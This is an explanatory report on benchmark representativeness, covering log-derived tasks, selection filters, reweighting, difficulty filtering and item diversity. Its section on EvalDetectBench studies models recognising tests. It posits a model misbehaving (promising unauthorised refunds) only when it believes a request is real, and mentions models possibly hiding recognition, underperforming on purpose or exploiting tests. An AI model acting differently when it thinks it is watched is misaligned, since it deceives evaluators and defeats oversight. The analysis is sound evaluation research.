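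All these calculations assume, but cannot ensure, that the items resemble a random draw from the population of interest. On a hundred distinct messages from the desk's billing set, model A's expected score is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 96%. A resolves 81% of the desk's real requests, which is outside the interval. With 10,000 billing messages, the interval would shrink to between 89.4 and 90.6%, and the desk would be more confident of the wrong figure. The interval is correct for billing messages like those in the set, but not for the desk's requests as a whole.

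### Items from logs of real use

The most direct way to make items resemble real use is to take them from records of that use. *RealClawBench* (2026) does this for AI agents that work with developers. Its 281 tasks are drawn from a log of 450,766 calls from sessions with an agent called OpenClaw.

| Stage | Number left | Removed at this step | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw calls | 450,766 | | |
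| Sessions | 110,170 | 75.6% | Calls from the same session become one record |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | 30.9% | Sessions in which the agent used no tools drop out |
| Cleaned | 40,713 | 46.5% | Noise from the software and repeated retries of the same task drop out |
| High-quality pool | 6,995 | 82.8% | Tasks that fail a quality screen drop out |
| Scorable | 5,260 | 24.8% | Tasks without a workable scorer drop out |
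| Candidates | 414 | 92.1% | The builders choose a sample |
| Final | 281 | 32.1% | Tasks that fail the last review drop out |

The first step only groups calls together, so it loses no work. The second narrows the target domain to tasks that use tools. Removing retries makes sense if the domain is a list of distinct tasks. But developers presumably retry when an agent has failed, so requests that gave the agent trouble make up a smaller share of the cleaned set than of the requests it received.

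The later filters could change the mix of tasks much more. Developers' vague or half-finished requests are part of real use but may fail the quality screen, and scorers are easier to write for tasks with a definite result. The builders therefore chose candidates to follow the mix in the 40,713 cleaned sessions instead of the mix among tasks that passed the quality screen. Common categories keep roughly their real shares, and rare ones get a guaranteed minimum so that the benchmark can measure performance on them.

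Restoring each category's share of the set after filtering does not restore the mix of items within the category. Suppose half of a support desk's fault reports are clear and half are vague, and a model resolves 90% of the clear ones and 40% of the vague ones. Its real pass rate on faults is 65%. If a quality screen removes the vague reports and the builder then restores faults to their true share of 25%, the measured pass rate on faults will be 90%.

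The size of a cut is also a poor measure of the damage it does. In a 1998 Dutch survey described by Schouten and colleagues, a second month of interviews raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, but the estimated share of people with a foreign-born parent fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, further from the 15.0% in the full sample. The damage depends on whether some groups are more likely than others to remain. A filter that kept half of the desk's billing messages and a fifth of the rest would keep 41% overall, but it would raise billing's share from 70% to 85%. A filter that kept 1% of every topic would leave the shares unchanged, apart from chance.

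Schouten and colleagues summarise this unevenness in an index, 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the units' chances of being kept. The index works badly when many filtering steps leave nearly every unit with a tiny chance, because the standard deviation is then small too. For a benchmark that keeps 281 of 76,155 sessions, the index can't fall below 0.88 however uneven the selection. It would be more informative for a builder to publish the proportion kept in each category at each step.

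Some filters redefine the domain a benchmark covers. *OnePred* (2026) tests whether a model can predict what a user will ask next. Part of its data comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first filter cut 3.2 million samples to 148,000, mainly by removing every language except English. The next removed about 80% of the remaining samples because a language model classified the user's next question as unpredictable. Removing these samples makes sense for a test of prediction, since it would be unfair to mark a model on questions that can't be predicted, but a score of 70% on the rest wouldn't mean that a model can predict 70% of English-speaking users' questions.

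*RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well models understand people from their conversations over time, handles a similar problem by keeping two samples separate. Its sampling frame is every user message in its collection. One sample has 1,227 messages, chosen without regard to whether a good reply needs memory of earlier conversations. The other has 373 messages that the builders searched for because a good reply does need that memory. The benchmark uses only the first sample for rates that describe the traffic, because an average over both samples would describe neither population.

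Even the first sample comes from at most 38 participants, because it includes at least 32 messages from each. It may represent their messages well, but it is much weaker evidence about other people's messages.

A builder can also compare an existing benchmark with a log of real queries. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) took a million queries from the logs of a search service for AI agents and compared their embeddings with those of queries from four benchmarks. Fewer than 0.4% of the logged queries had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to any benchmark query. The researchers took this as a sign that the logs reflected varied use rather than people running benchmarks.

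The figure alone is not enough to conclude that the four benchmarks are unrepresentative. Most distinct queries in the log were rare, so even a random sample of a few thousand logged queries might closely resemble only a small part of the rest. A fairer check would draw a random sample the same size as the benchmarks and see how much of the log it matched.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

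Even a perfectly proportioned set will give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or from real use (333).

Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether someone had a real need for the output. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

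They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did better than the older ones. The most recent models in the study came out in March 2026, so today's leading models may well do better.

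AUROC is more informative here than the share of tests a model labels correctly. Three of the models gave high scores to almost all the benchmarks, as would a model that called everything a test. In a separate experiment with six models and real coding sessions, about half of the answers wrongly identified the session as a test.

Some clues that an item is a test are easy to remove. One item from GDPval, a benchmark of office work, is a request for a spreadsheet that includes the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 described the task as looking like ordinary business, where people also review work.

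Other clues have nothing to do with the items. All six models in the coding experiment rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and had each judging model write its own reply, most of this effect disappeared, so it came mainly from the style of the replies.

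This complicates an otherwise attractive way to build tests from logs, in which the model under test replaces the last reply in a real conversation with its own. The user's words are real, but the earlier replies may be in another model's style. Li and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when they replaced the last nine messages.

Recognition distorts a result only if it also changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it thinks a request is real and at a rate *s* when it thinks the request is a test. It takes a share *q* of test items, and a share *f* of real requests, to be tests. The test then overstates the real rate of misbehaviour by

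(*q* − *f*)(*s* − *r*).

A negative result means the test makes the model look safer than it is. At the support desk, a model might promise unauthorised refunds in 4% of the billing disputes it thinks are real and in none it thinks are tests. If it thinks 80% of the test items and 30% of the real disputes are tests, the desk will measure a rate of 0.8%, while the real rate is 2.8%. The error is zero if the model can't tell test items from real disputes, so that *q* equals *f*, or if its belief doesn't affect what it does. Adding test items or improving the topic shares wouldn't reduce this error.

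EvalDetectBench provides evidence that *q* and *f* can differ, but none about *s* and *r*. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question during ordinary work. They therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but the bound fails if models hide what they recognise, and nobody has ruled that out. The real transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

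Li and colleagues cite other experiments as evidence that test awareness changes behaviour. Researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed as well. The concern is therefore strongest for tests of how a model tends to behave, and weaker for tests of what it can do, because a model would have to underperform on purpose or exploit the test to distort those results.

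### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible, given the system's intended purpose. The data sets must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will operate, as far as the purpose requires.

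The article ties "representative" to a population by referring to the system's intended purpose, which is part of what Chasalow and Levy ask for. A company that sells software for screening job applicants in Portugal would struggle to justify testing it only on American CVs. But the article doesn't set a threshold for "sufficiently" or specify a sampling method. It also concerns the data used for a particular high-risk system, so it doesn't directly govern public benchmarks of general ability.

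Under the original Act, these rules would apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

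## Correcting a skewed mix of items

If a test set's mix of categories differs from that of real use, the builder can often correct the score without writing new items. The builder multiplies the score in each category by that category's share of real use and adds up the results. This requires a reasonable estimate of the shares and at least a few items in every category.

### Weighting by real use

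Suppose a software company is choosing between two models, A and B, using a benchmark with 800 coding items and 200 writing items. Model A passes 90% of the coding items and 60% of the writing items. Model B passes 75% and 80%. Without reweighting, A leads 84% to 76%. But if the company's real use is 20% coding and 80% writing, A's weighted score is 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 60 = 66% and B's is 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 80 = 79%, so B is the better choice.

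A rough estimate of the shares is enough for the company to choose. A is 15 points better at coding and B is 20 points better at writing, so they tie when coding makes up 20/35, or 57%, of use. If a log shows that coding makes up somewhere between 10% and 40% of use, B scores higher overall. If one model led in both categories, it would score higher under any weighting.

Changing the weights can also leave a ranking unchanged. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the 57 subjects of MMLU in three ways: equally, by number of items, and with extra weight on science and technical subjects. The top model scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, but the models ranked in the same order each time.

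Weighting also makes a score less precise. Each item's weight is its category's share of use divided by its share of the benchmark, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for coding and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for writing. If *w* is the weight of an item, the effective sample size is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

Here Σ*w* is 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000 and Σ*w*² is 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 items is about 308. Precision falls even if no two items are related, because the 200 writing items now account for 80% of the score. Adding 100 writing items would raise the effective sample size to 458, while no number of extra coding items could raise it above 313.

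The formula is approximate because it assumes that results vary equally in every category. A direct calculation gives A a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 items in the right proportions. Weighting is still better than discarding items, because the company would have to discard 750 coding items to get the right proportions, leaving only 250 items in all.

The categories can also be levels of difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people. It dropped rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer, which left a different subset of questions for each person. An easier subset could have made a writing style look easier for models to understand. The paper therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well models did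 on them, then weighted each person's remaining questions to restore the original mix.

### Real use that no item tests

Weighting can't supply results for a category that has no items. If a share *u* of real use is untested, the model's true pass rate is

(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*,

where *a* is its weighted score on the tested part and *b* is its unknown pass rate on the rest. With *u* = 0.3 and *a* = 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The range is 30 points wide however many items the benchmark has.

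The gap between two models is even less certain, because the untested part could shift it by 30 points in either direction. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, calculates how large a difference on the untested part would reverse a comparison. If model A leads by 10 points on the tested 70%, that contributes 7 points to its overall lead, so model B is better overall only if it leads by more than about 23 points (7/0.3) on the untested 30%. Someone who knows both models may find that implausible, but the benchmark results can't rule it out.

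Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mainly for recommending products, searching text and filling gaps in databases of facts. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came from. Li could restore the excluded part of one benchmark, a test of predicting links between word meanings. Restoring it reversed 1 of 15 comparisons between models, and only on one of two common metrics. One benchmark is too few to show how often exclusions matter.

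Even a small sample of the missing category greatly reduces the uncertainty in the overall score. With 30 new items, the standard error for that category is at most about 9 points. Because the category makes up 30% of use, it adds at most about 2.7 points of uncertainty to the overall score, compared with a 30-point range when the category has no items.

### Oversampling on purpose

Builders sometimes skew a test set deliberately because rare cases can do the most harm. Suppose the support desk receives 100,000 messages a year, of which 100 report a hacked account. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of these. The desk could instead include all 100, plus a random 1% of the other messages (999).

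To estimate the overall pass rate, the desk weights each item by 1 divided by its probability of selection, a method called inverse probability weighting. The hacked-account messages have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 100. If a model resolves 50% of the hacked-account messages and 80% of the rest, its unweighted score is 77.3% and its weighted score is 80.0%. The effective sample size is 1,001, so the extra messages don't reduce overall precision. Weighting greatly reduces precision only when a few items must represent a large share of use.

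The desk selected these messages by topic, which doesn't depend on outcomes. Selecting cases by their outcome can make a good model look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. If a benchmark builder keeps every wet day and a tenth of the dry ones, the set has 50 wet days and 5 dry ones. Rain fell on 91% of those days, so the 50% forecast looks much too low even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original 100.

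In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a model that predicts rain over Germany up to half an hour ahead from satellite images. Heavy rain is rare, so developers usually train and test such models on datasets that overrepresent rain. The researchers used an existing sampling scheme that gave a dry scene a 0.4% chance of inclusion and rainier scenes a higher chance. They trained one model on a sample skewed in this way and another on a uniform random sample of the same size. They tested each model on a skewed set and a uniform set, both with 122,644 image sequences.

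The table shows the area where each model predicted at least light rain, divided by the area where it fell. A value above 1 means the model predicted rain over too large an area.

| Training data | Skewed test set | Uniform test set | Skewed test set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.69 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Uniform | 0.59 | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Both models seem to predict too little light rain on the skewed test set, but they predict too much on the uniform set, which resembles the weather a forecaster would face. Weighting each scene in the skewed set by the inverse of its recorded chance of inclusion almost exactly recovered the uniform results.

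A developer who relied on the unweighted skewed set would also tune the model in the wrong direction. Metzl and colleagues varied a setting that controls how strongly the satellite images steer the forecast. On the skewed set, raising it from 1 to 4 improved almost every score and brought the light-rain ratio from 0.69 to 0.94. On the uniform set, the same change raised the light-rain ratio from 1.54 to 2.06 and the ratio for the heaviest rain from 0.69 to 6.47.

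The model trained on skewed data was better at predicting where rain would fall, though slightly worse calibrated. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model on each sample. The difference between the test sets is more certain because it appeared in both models.

The correction works only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of being included. Metzl and colleagues note that it can't be applied to SEVIR, a popular collection of storm data, because its makers selected the events. Many AI benchmarks have the same problem because their builders drop every item that is too easy for models.

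### Keeping only the items that models fail

One good reason to prefer difficult items is that they make improvements easier to detect. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many items to detect.

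Using one model's failures to decide which items are difficult can distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each pass 80% of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. If a builder keeps only the 200 items that A failed, A's recorded answers score 0, while B passes about 160 of the 200 and still scores about 80%. Two equally accurate models now appear about 80 percentage points apart. If B had made exactly the same errors as A, it would also score 0.

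Bowman and Dahl object that filtering items against a model rewards new models for being different rather than better. A developer could top the leaderboard with a model that makes as many errors as the one used for filtering, as long as the errors are different. The filter can also remove all the items that test a skill the task requires, if the filtering model has already mastered it, so a new model that lacked the skill would lose no points. They accept that filtering can remove items with trivial giveaways, but they don't think this makes the remaining set a valid test.

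In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the concern by filtering four language datasets with each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models generally lowered scores across models, and the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Models scored especially low when they shared a base model with the filter. The filtered sets also contained disproportionately many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of their difficulty may have come from doubtful answer keys.

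Part of the change in rankings was probably noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%. When scores fall in such a narrow range, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank.

Recent benchmarks often use a panel of models to choose items, which spreads the penalty for taking part across the panel. Li shows that a member can't gain from its own vote, because the vote matters only when the other members are split so that it decides whether an item stays. The item then stays if the member failed it and is removed if the member passed it. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, taking part lowered a member's score by an average of 4.07 points with a panel of 8 and 0.39 points with a panel of 96.

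Filtering questions with a panel of models can also put related models at a disadvantage. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family lost 0.66 points compared with similar outsiders. A real example is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that dropped questions more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models. Li ranked models on all the original MMLU questions and again on only those that survived. Among models that were unrelated to the panel and scored clearly above chance, the order changed no more than it would on a random subset of questions. When descendants of the panel models were included, Li found 36 clear reversals, and in each one the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2.

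*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, kept only questions that all five of its filtering models got wrong. It used filtering models with downloadable weights so that the proprietary models to be evaluated would have no part in the selection. This avoids penalizing a proprietary model by selecting questions it got wrong, though one that resembles a filtering model could still be at a disadvantage. The questions also still over-represent whatever the five filtering models found hard.

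A builder who wants both difficult items and an estimate of ordinary performance could keep a random 5% of the items the filter rejects and give each a weight of 20. Every item would then have a known chance of inclusion.

### What Humanity's First Exam can show

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a difficulty filter to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an initial question and three close variants. The builders kept an initial question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied the same rule to variants using seven models.

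This filter strongly favours questions that models sometimes get wrong. If each of the five models fails a question in 5% of attempts, the question has a 64% chance of getting through (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If each fails it in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 2%. The benchmark's failure rates therefore don't measure how often models fail at simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark isn't a uniform sample of everyday queries.

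The builders applied the opposite filter for people. Four people tried each initial question, and the builders dropped those that fewer than three solved. After this step and an audit for ambiguous or faulty questions, people's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8%. The final set favours questions that people pass and earlier models sometimes fail, which biases any comparison with people against models. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly in 97.8% of single attempts.

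The benchmark is good evidence that particular weaknesses exist and persist. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the builders had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't selected using those models' failures. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

It can also show how consistently a model answers these questions. With four tries at each question, each of the top 12 models almost always solved at least one question in a group, but they got all 16 answers right in 63.0% to 92.4% of groups, depending on the model. This gap is probably wider than it would be on typical easy questions, because the filter favours questions with inconsistent results.

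Comparing the same model under two conditions is safer because the items are the same in both. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups it answered entirely correctly rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. More reasoning evidently did little to reduce its perception errors on these items.

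Rankings between companies need more caution. Three of the seven filtering models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, whose models took first, second and fourth place. Newer Google and Anthropic models may share weaknesses with the older ones that helped choose the questions. Li's estimate of 0.66 points suggests the effect would be small, but it comes from programming tasks and a different filtering rule, and nobody has measured the effect here.

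### Frequency, stakes or equal weights

Matching the mix of real use is one way to weight categories. The software company could also weight every category equally, or weight failures by how much they cost. Suppose a coding failure costs ten times as much as a writing failure. Multiplying each category's share of use by its cost per failure, as for weighted coverage, gives coding 71% of the weight (2 out of 2.8).

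| Weighting | Weight on coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency of use | 20% | 66% | 79% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% | 77.5% |
| By frequency and cost | 71% | 81.4% | 76.4% |

B is the better choice under the first two weightings, and A is better under the third. The choice changes when a coding failure counts 5.3 times as much as a writing failure. The benchmark's original mix also suits the third weighting far better, giving its 1,000 items an effective sample size of 956 instead of 308.

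The case for weighting by frequency is that it estimates how often the model will succeed for its users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic model of what can go wrong without it. In it, tasks lie along a line, and an AI model knows the correct answers only at scattered points. The AI model estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be larger in longer gaps. Users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, so more of them land in long gaps than in short ones.

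Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one. The average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark with one item per gap corresponds to the 5-metre average, so it understates the errors users encounter.

In general, the experienced average is 1 + CV² times the plain average, where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, and 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the known points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and the factor is 2, so equal weighting makes the expected error look half as large as it is. Adding more points at random shrinks the average gap but doesn't change the factor.

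This conclusion depends on use being spread evenly over the tasks. Developers may collect more training data for popular tasks, and users would then spend more of their time in short gaps. If 80% of use fell on the 2-metre span, the average gap users experience would be only 3.2 metres, and equal weighting would make the AI model look worse than it is for them. Gans's model shows that equal weights can mislead, but finding the direction of the error requires data on use.

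Usage data have their own bias, because people may avoid tasks they expect a model to fail. Bowman and Dahl similarly note that questions taken from a product's users reflect what those users think the product can do. Gans describes a trap in which people who delegate only tasks they already consider safe may never discover that a newer model has improved at the others. Weighting tasks by how often they appear in these people's logs would give those improvements little or no weight.

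Weighting items by their stakes gives more weight to rare but serious failures, which barely count under frequency weights. In Gans's model, each user has a tolerance for error, which is lower when mistakes are serious or hard to check. Relying on an AI system for every task is worthwhile only if its expected error is below that tolerance, so the same system can be good enough for drafting emails but not for legal advice. But someone has to put a number on how serious the mistakes are, and the company's choice between A and B depends on whether that number is above or below 5.3.

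Equal weights require neither logs nor costs, and they stop a large category from outweighing a small one. They are a sensible default for a public benchmark whose users have very different needs. But like coverage figures, they depend on how the builder divides the subject. If the builder split coding into Python, JavaScript and databases, and each model did equally well on all three, coding would have 75% of the weight. A would then lead by 82.5% to 76.3%, even though neither the models nor their use had changed.

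When rare failures have very serious consequences, Gans recommends reporting measures such as the result in the worst group of tasks alongside the average. The lowest category score is 60% for A and 75% for B, so a company that can't tolerate a weak area would choose B whatever the weights. A company can also use category scores to assign each model the work it does best. If the software company can sort its requests reliably, it can send coding to A and writing to B, and expect a pass rate of 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 80 = 82%, which is higher than either model would achieve alone.

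## How automatic generators are made to vary their items

When a language model writes a benchmark's items, a fixed prompt tends to produce the same few ideas, so the main methods for adding variety change the instructions from one item to the next. Builders can use these methods to try to prevent missing categories and a lack of variety within categories. Weighting the finished benchmark can correct its proportions, but it can't fix either of those problems.

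### Why one prompt gives similar items

A language model writes by choosing each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. If a builder sends the same prompt in a hundred separate calls, each call starts from the same probabilities and has no record of the others' output, so common ideas recur and rare ones may never appear. Suppose a model asked for a support-desk message writes about a customer's death in 0.5% of calls. The chance that a hundred calls produce no such message is 61% (0.995<sup>100</sup>).

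Training can make common ideas even more common. Most chatbots go through preference training, in which people compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour answers a model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their choices therefore shifts the model further towards typical answers, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse. It isn't inevitable, since the same paper found that some models' output was more varied than the data it was supposed to match.

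Particular training texts can also cause repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how researchers traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's training data.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times to each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. In their own tests, 20 to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains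 after allowing for the shared subject and format.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the ideas in 750 metaphors about time. About 80% compared time to a river, and the remaining labels covered 36 other comparisons. The models could produce these alternatives but rarely did. Changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. One simple change is to ask for many items in a single call, so the model can take into account those it has already written. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several answers with their probabilities. Neither technique specifies which parts of a subject to cover.

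### Assigned attributes

A builder can make a generator vary its items by specifying some features of each one. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, did this for news articles, product reviews and online posts. For the news articles, ChatGPT suggested attributes such as location and style, along with possible values for each, and the researchers chose the best. A program then picked a random value for each attribute and added it to the prompt. Each of the 26 news topics had 600 possible combinations of subtopic, location, style and length.

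Items on the same topic were less alike when the prompt included attributes than when it was plain. Their average cosine similarity fell from 0.818 to 0.474 for Reddit posts, compared with 0.261 for real posts. For news, it fell from 0.568 to 0.474, but the average over the whole set rose from 0.135 to 0.182 because articles on different topics became more alike. This may be because every topic used the same six locations and five styles.

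The effect on location shows how diversity and representativeness can conflict. With the plain prompt, a classifier placed 68% of the generated articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Assigning continents at random gave a fairly even spread. But the real articles, which came from the *New York Times*, also leaned heavily towards North America. Yu and colleagues reasonably wanted training data without this regional bias, but the even spread would have made a test meant to represent the newspaper's articles less representative. Random combinations can also be implausible. One generated article on the topic "federal budget" reported a federal budget proposal in Tokyo, although Japan has no federal government.

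Builders can control how diverse the items are by assigning attributes to them, and a large enough set will cover the listed values. This makes the set more representative only if the builder draws the values in their real proportions.

### BenchMaker and its ablation

BenchMaker, the generator by Yuan and colleagues, uses assigned attributes to write multiple-choice tests. Its only input is a short description of the ability to be tested, and it uses GPT-4o mini by default to write the items.

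1. The program gives the model a random selection of attributes and values prepared in advance.
2. It adds eight of the hardest items written so far, along with strategies for writing difficult ones, and asks for something harder. Items that have often served as examples get lower priority, so that the same few don't shape the whole set.
3. The model writes the question, reasoning, options and answer, checking each part and starting again if it finds an error.
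4. From five candidates, the program keeps the one whose word-frequency entropy differs most from that of the example items.
5. The model answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and settles on a final key. The share of attempts that disagree with the key becomes the item's difficulty label.

Yuan and colleagues compared the results with three human-written benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They generated 500 items for each subject area and drew the same number from the human benchmark. The figures are averages of three runs.

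| Benchmark | Writer | Word entropy | Mean embedding distance | "Knowledge diversity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | People | 8.05 | 0.665 | 0.349 |
| | Plain prompt | 7.09 | 0.618 | 0.365 |
| | BenchMaker | 8.98 | 0.681 | 0.403 |
| MMLU-Pro | People | 10.40 | 0.731 | 0.307 |
| | Plain prompt | 9.61 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
| | BenchMaker | 10.17 | 0.728 | 0.395 |
| HellaSwag | People | 9.17 | 0.655 | 0.384 |
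| | Plain prompt | 8.17 | 0.660 | 0.396 |
| | BenchMaker | 9.05 | 0.663 | 0.421 |

On MATH, the plain prompt's items were less diverse than the human items in both wording and meaning, while BenchMaker's were more diverse in both. On MMLU-Pro, the human items were more diverse than either generated set in wording and meaning. On HellaSwag, the human items were the most diverse in wording, but BenchMaker's and the plain prompt's items scored slightly higher than them in meaning.

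An ablation, in which the researchers added BenchMaker's techniques one at a time, shows where the gains on MATH came from.

| Version | Word entropy | Mean embedding distance | "Knowledge diversity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.09 | 0.618 | 0.365 |
| With attributes | 8.27 | 0.675 | 0.360 |
| With attributes and choice among candidates | 8.65 | 0.677 | 0.366 |

Attributes account for most of the improvement. Choosing among candidates raised word entropy but barely changed the embedding distance. Because the program uses word entropy to choose, the increase is weak evidence that the items cover more topics.

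The embedding distances can't rule out repetition either, because duplicates barely lower an average taken over all pairs. A set of 500 items could consist of just 50 distinct items repeated ten times each, and if those 50 were 0.681 apart on average, the set would still score 0.669, which is higher than MATH's score. BenchMaker also compares each candidate only with its example items, so a near-copy of any other earlier item could get through.

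Yuan and colleagues concluded from the flat last column that more varied wording doesn't necessarily mean a broader test of knowledge. That may be true, but their score couldn't have shown a broader test, because it depends only on how accurate the models are. The score later rose to 0.403 when the researchers added the steps that make items harder. It fell back to 0.365, the same as for the plain prompt, when they removed the answer options from the finished MATH items. Removing the options didn't change the topics covered, but more models failed the questions.

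Adding the attributes also lowered the items' soundness score from 0.665 to 0.611. The score reflects how often a language model judged items to be sound, on a scale where the human benchmark scores 1. The self-checks raised it above 0.665, but a manual review of 80 finished items still found six faulty ones.

The accuracies of 12 models on BenchMaker's version of MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.967 with their accuracies on the original, compared with 0.850 for the version made with the plain prompt. The models ranged from early chatbots with 7 billion parameters to much stronger systems, so differences in general ability could explain much of this agreement. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two sets have the same mix of items.

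BenchMaker steers its items toward diversity, but no step checks their coverage against an independent list of the domain's parts. It also has no data on real use, so the items' representativeness depends entirely on the description and the attributes.

### User and question types

A builder can specify who is asking and what kind of question they ask, instead of specifying general attributes. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataMorgana, which does this for systems that look up documents and answer from them. The builder writes a configuration file that lists types of user and question, each with a plain-language description and, optionally, a probability.

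For each item, the program draws one type of user and one option from each way of classifying questions. It then picks a document and puts these choices and the document into a prompt. The model writes three questions with answers, a filter removes those that break the instructions or aren't faithful to the document, and the program chooses one of the rest at random.

The standard configuration classifies questions by whether they seek a short fact or a longer explanation, whether they begin with some background, how the user phrases them, and whether they reuse the document's wording. These four traits have 2, 2, 4 and 2 options, which makes 32 combinations. One resulting question about COVID-19 research, "death rate 1918 influenza young adults", reads like a web search. Another begins with the user's situation, "I live in a tropical area."

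Filice and colleagues generated 2,019 questions from 147 medical articles, using four user types: patients, doctors, clinical researchers and public health authorities. They also tested versions without user types or question types.

| Version | Questions sharing a four-word phrase with another | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 92.0% | 0.301 |
| User types only | 90.8% | 0.296 |
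| Question types only | 40.1% | 0.247 |
| Both | 37.2% | 0.249 |

Question types accounted for nearly all of the increase in diversity. They mostly control a question's form, which would explain why they reduced repeated phrases by more than half but similarity in meaning by only about a sixth. User types added little. Similarly, BenchMaker's developers found that giving the model different personas did little to increase diversity on MATH.

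User types may still matter in ways these measures don't capture. Technical terms are rare, so measures of wording tend to give higher scores to questions that use them. When Filice and colleagues compared questions from simulated experts with questions from simulated non-experts, the expert set scored as more diverse on every measure. Adding patients' questions to a set of doctors' questions could therefore make the set more like real use but lower its diversity score.

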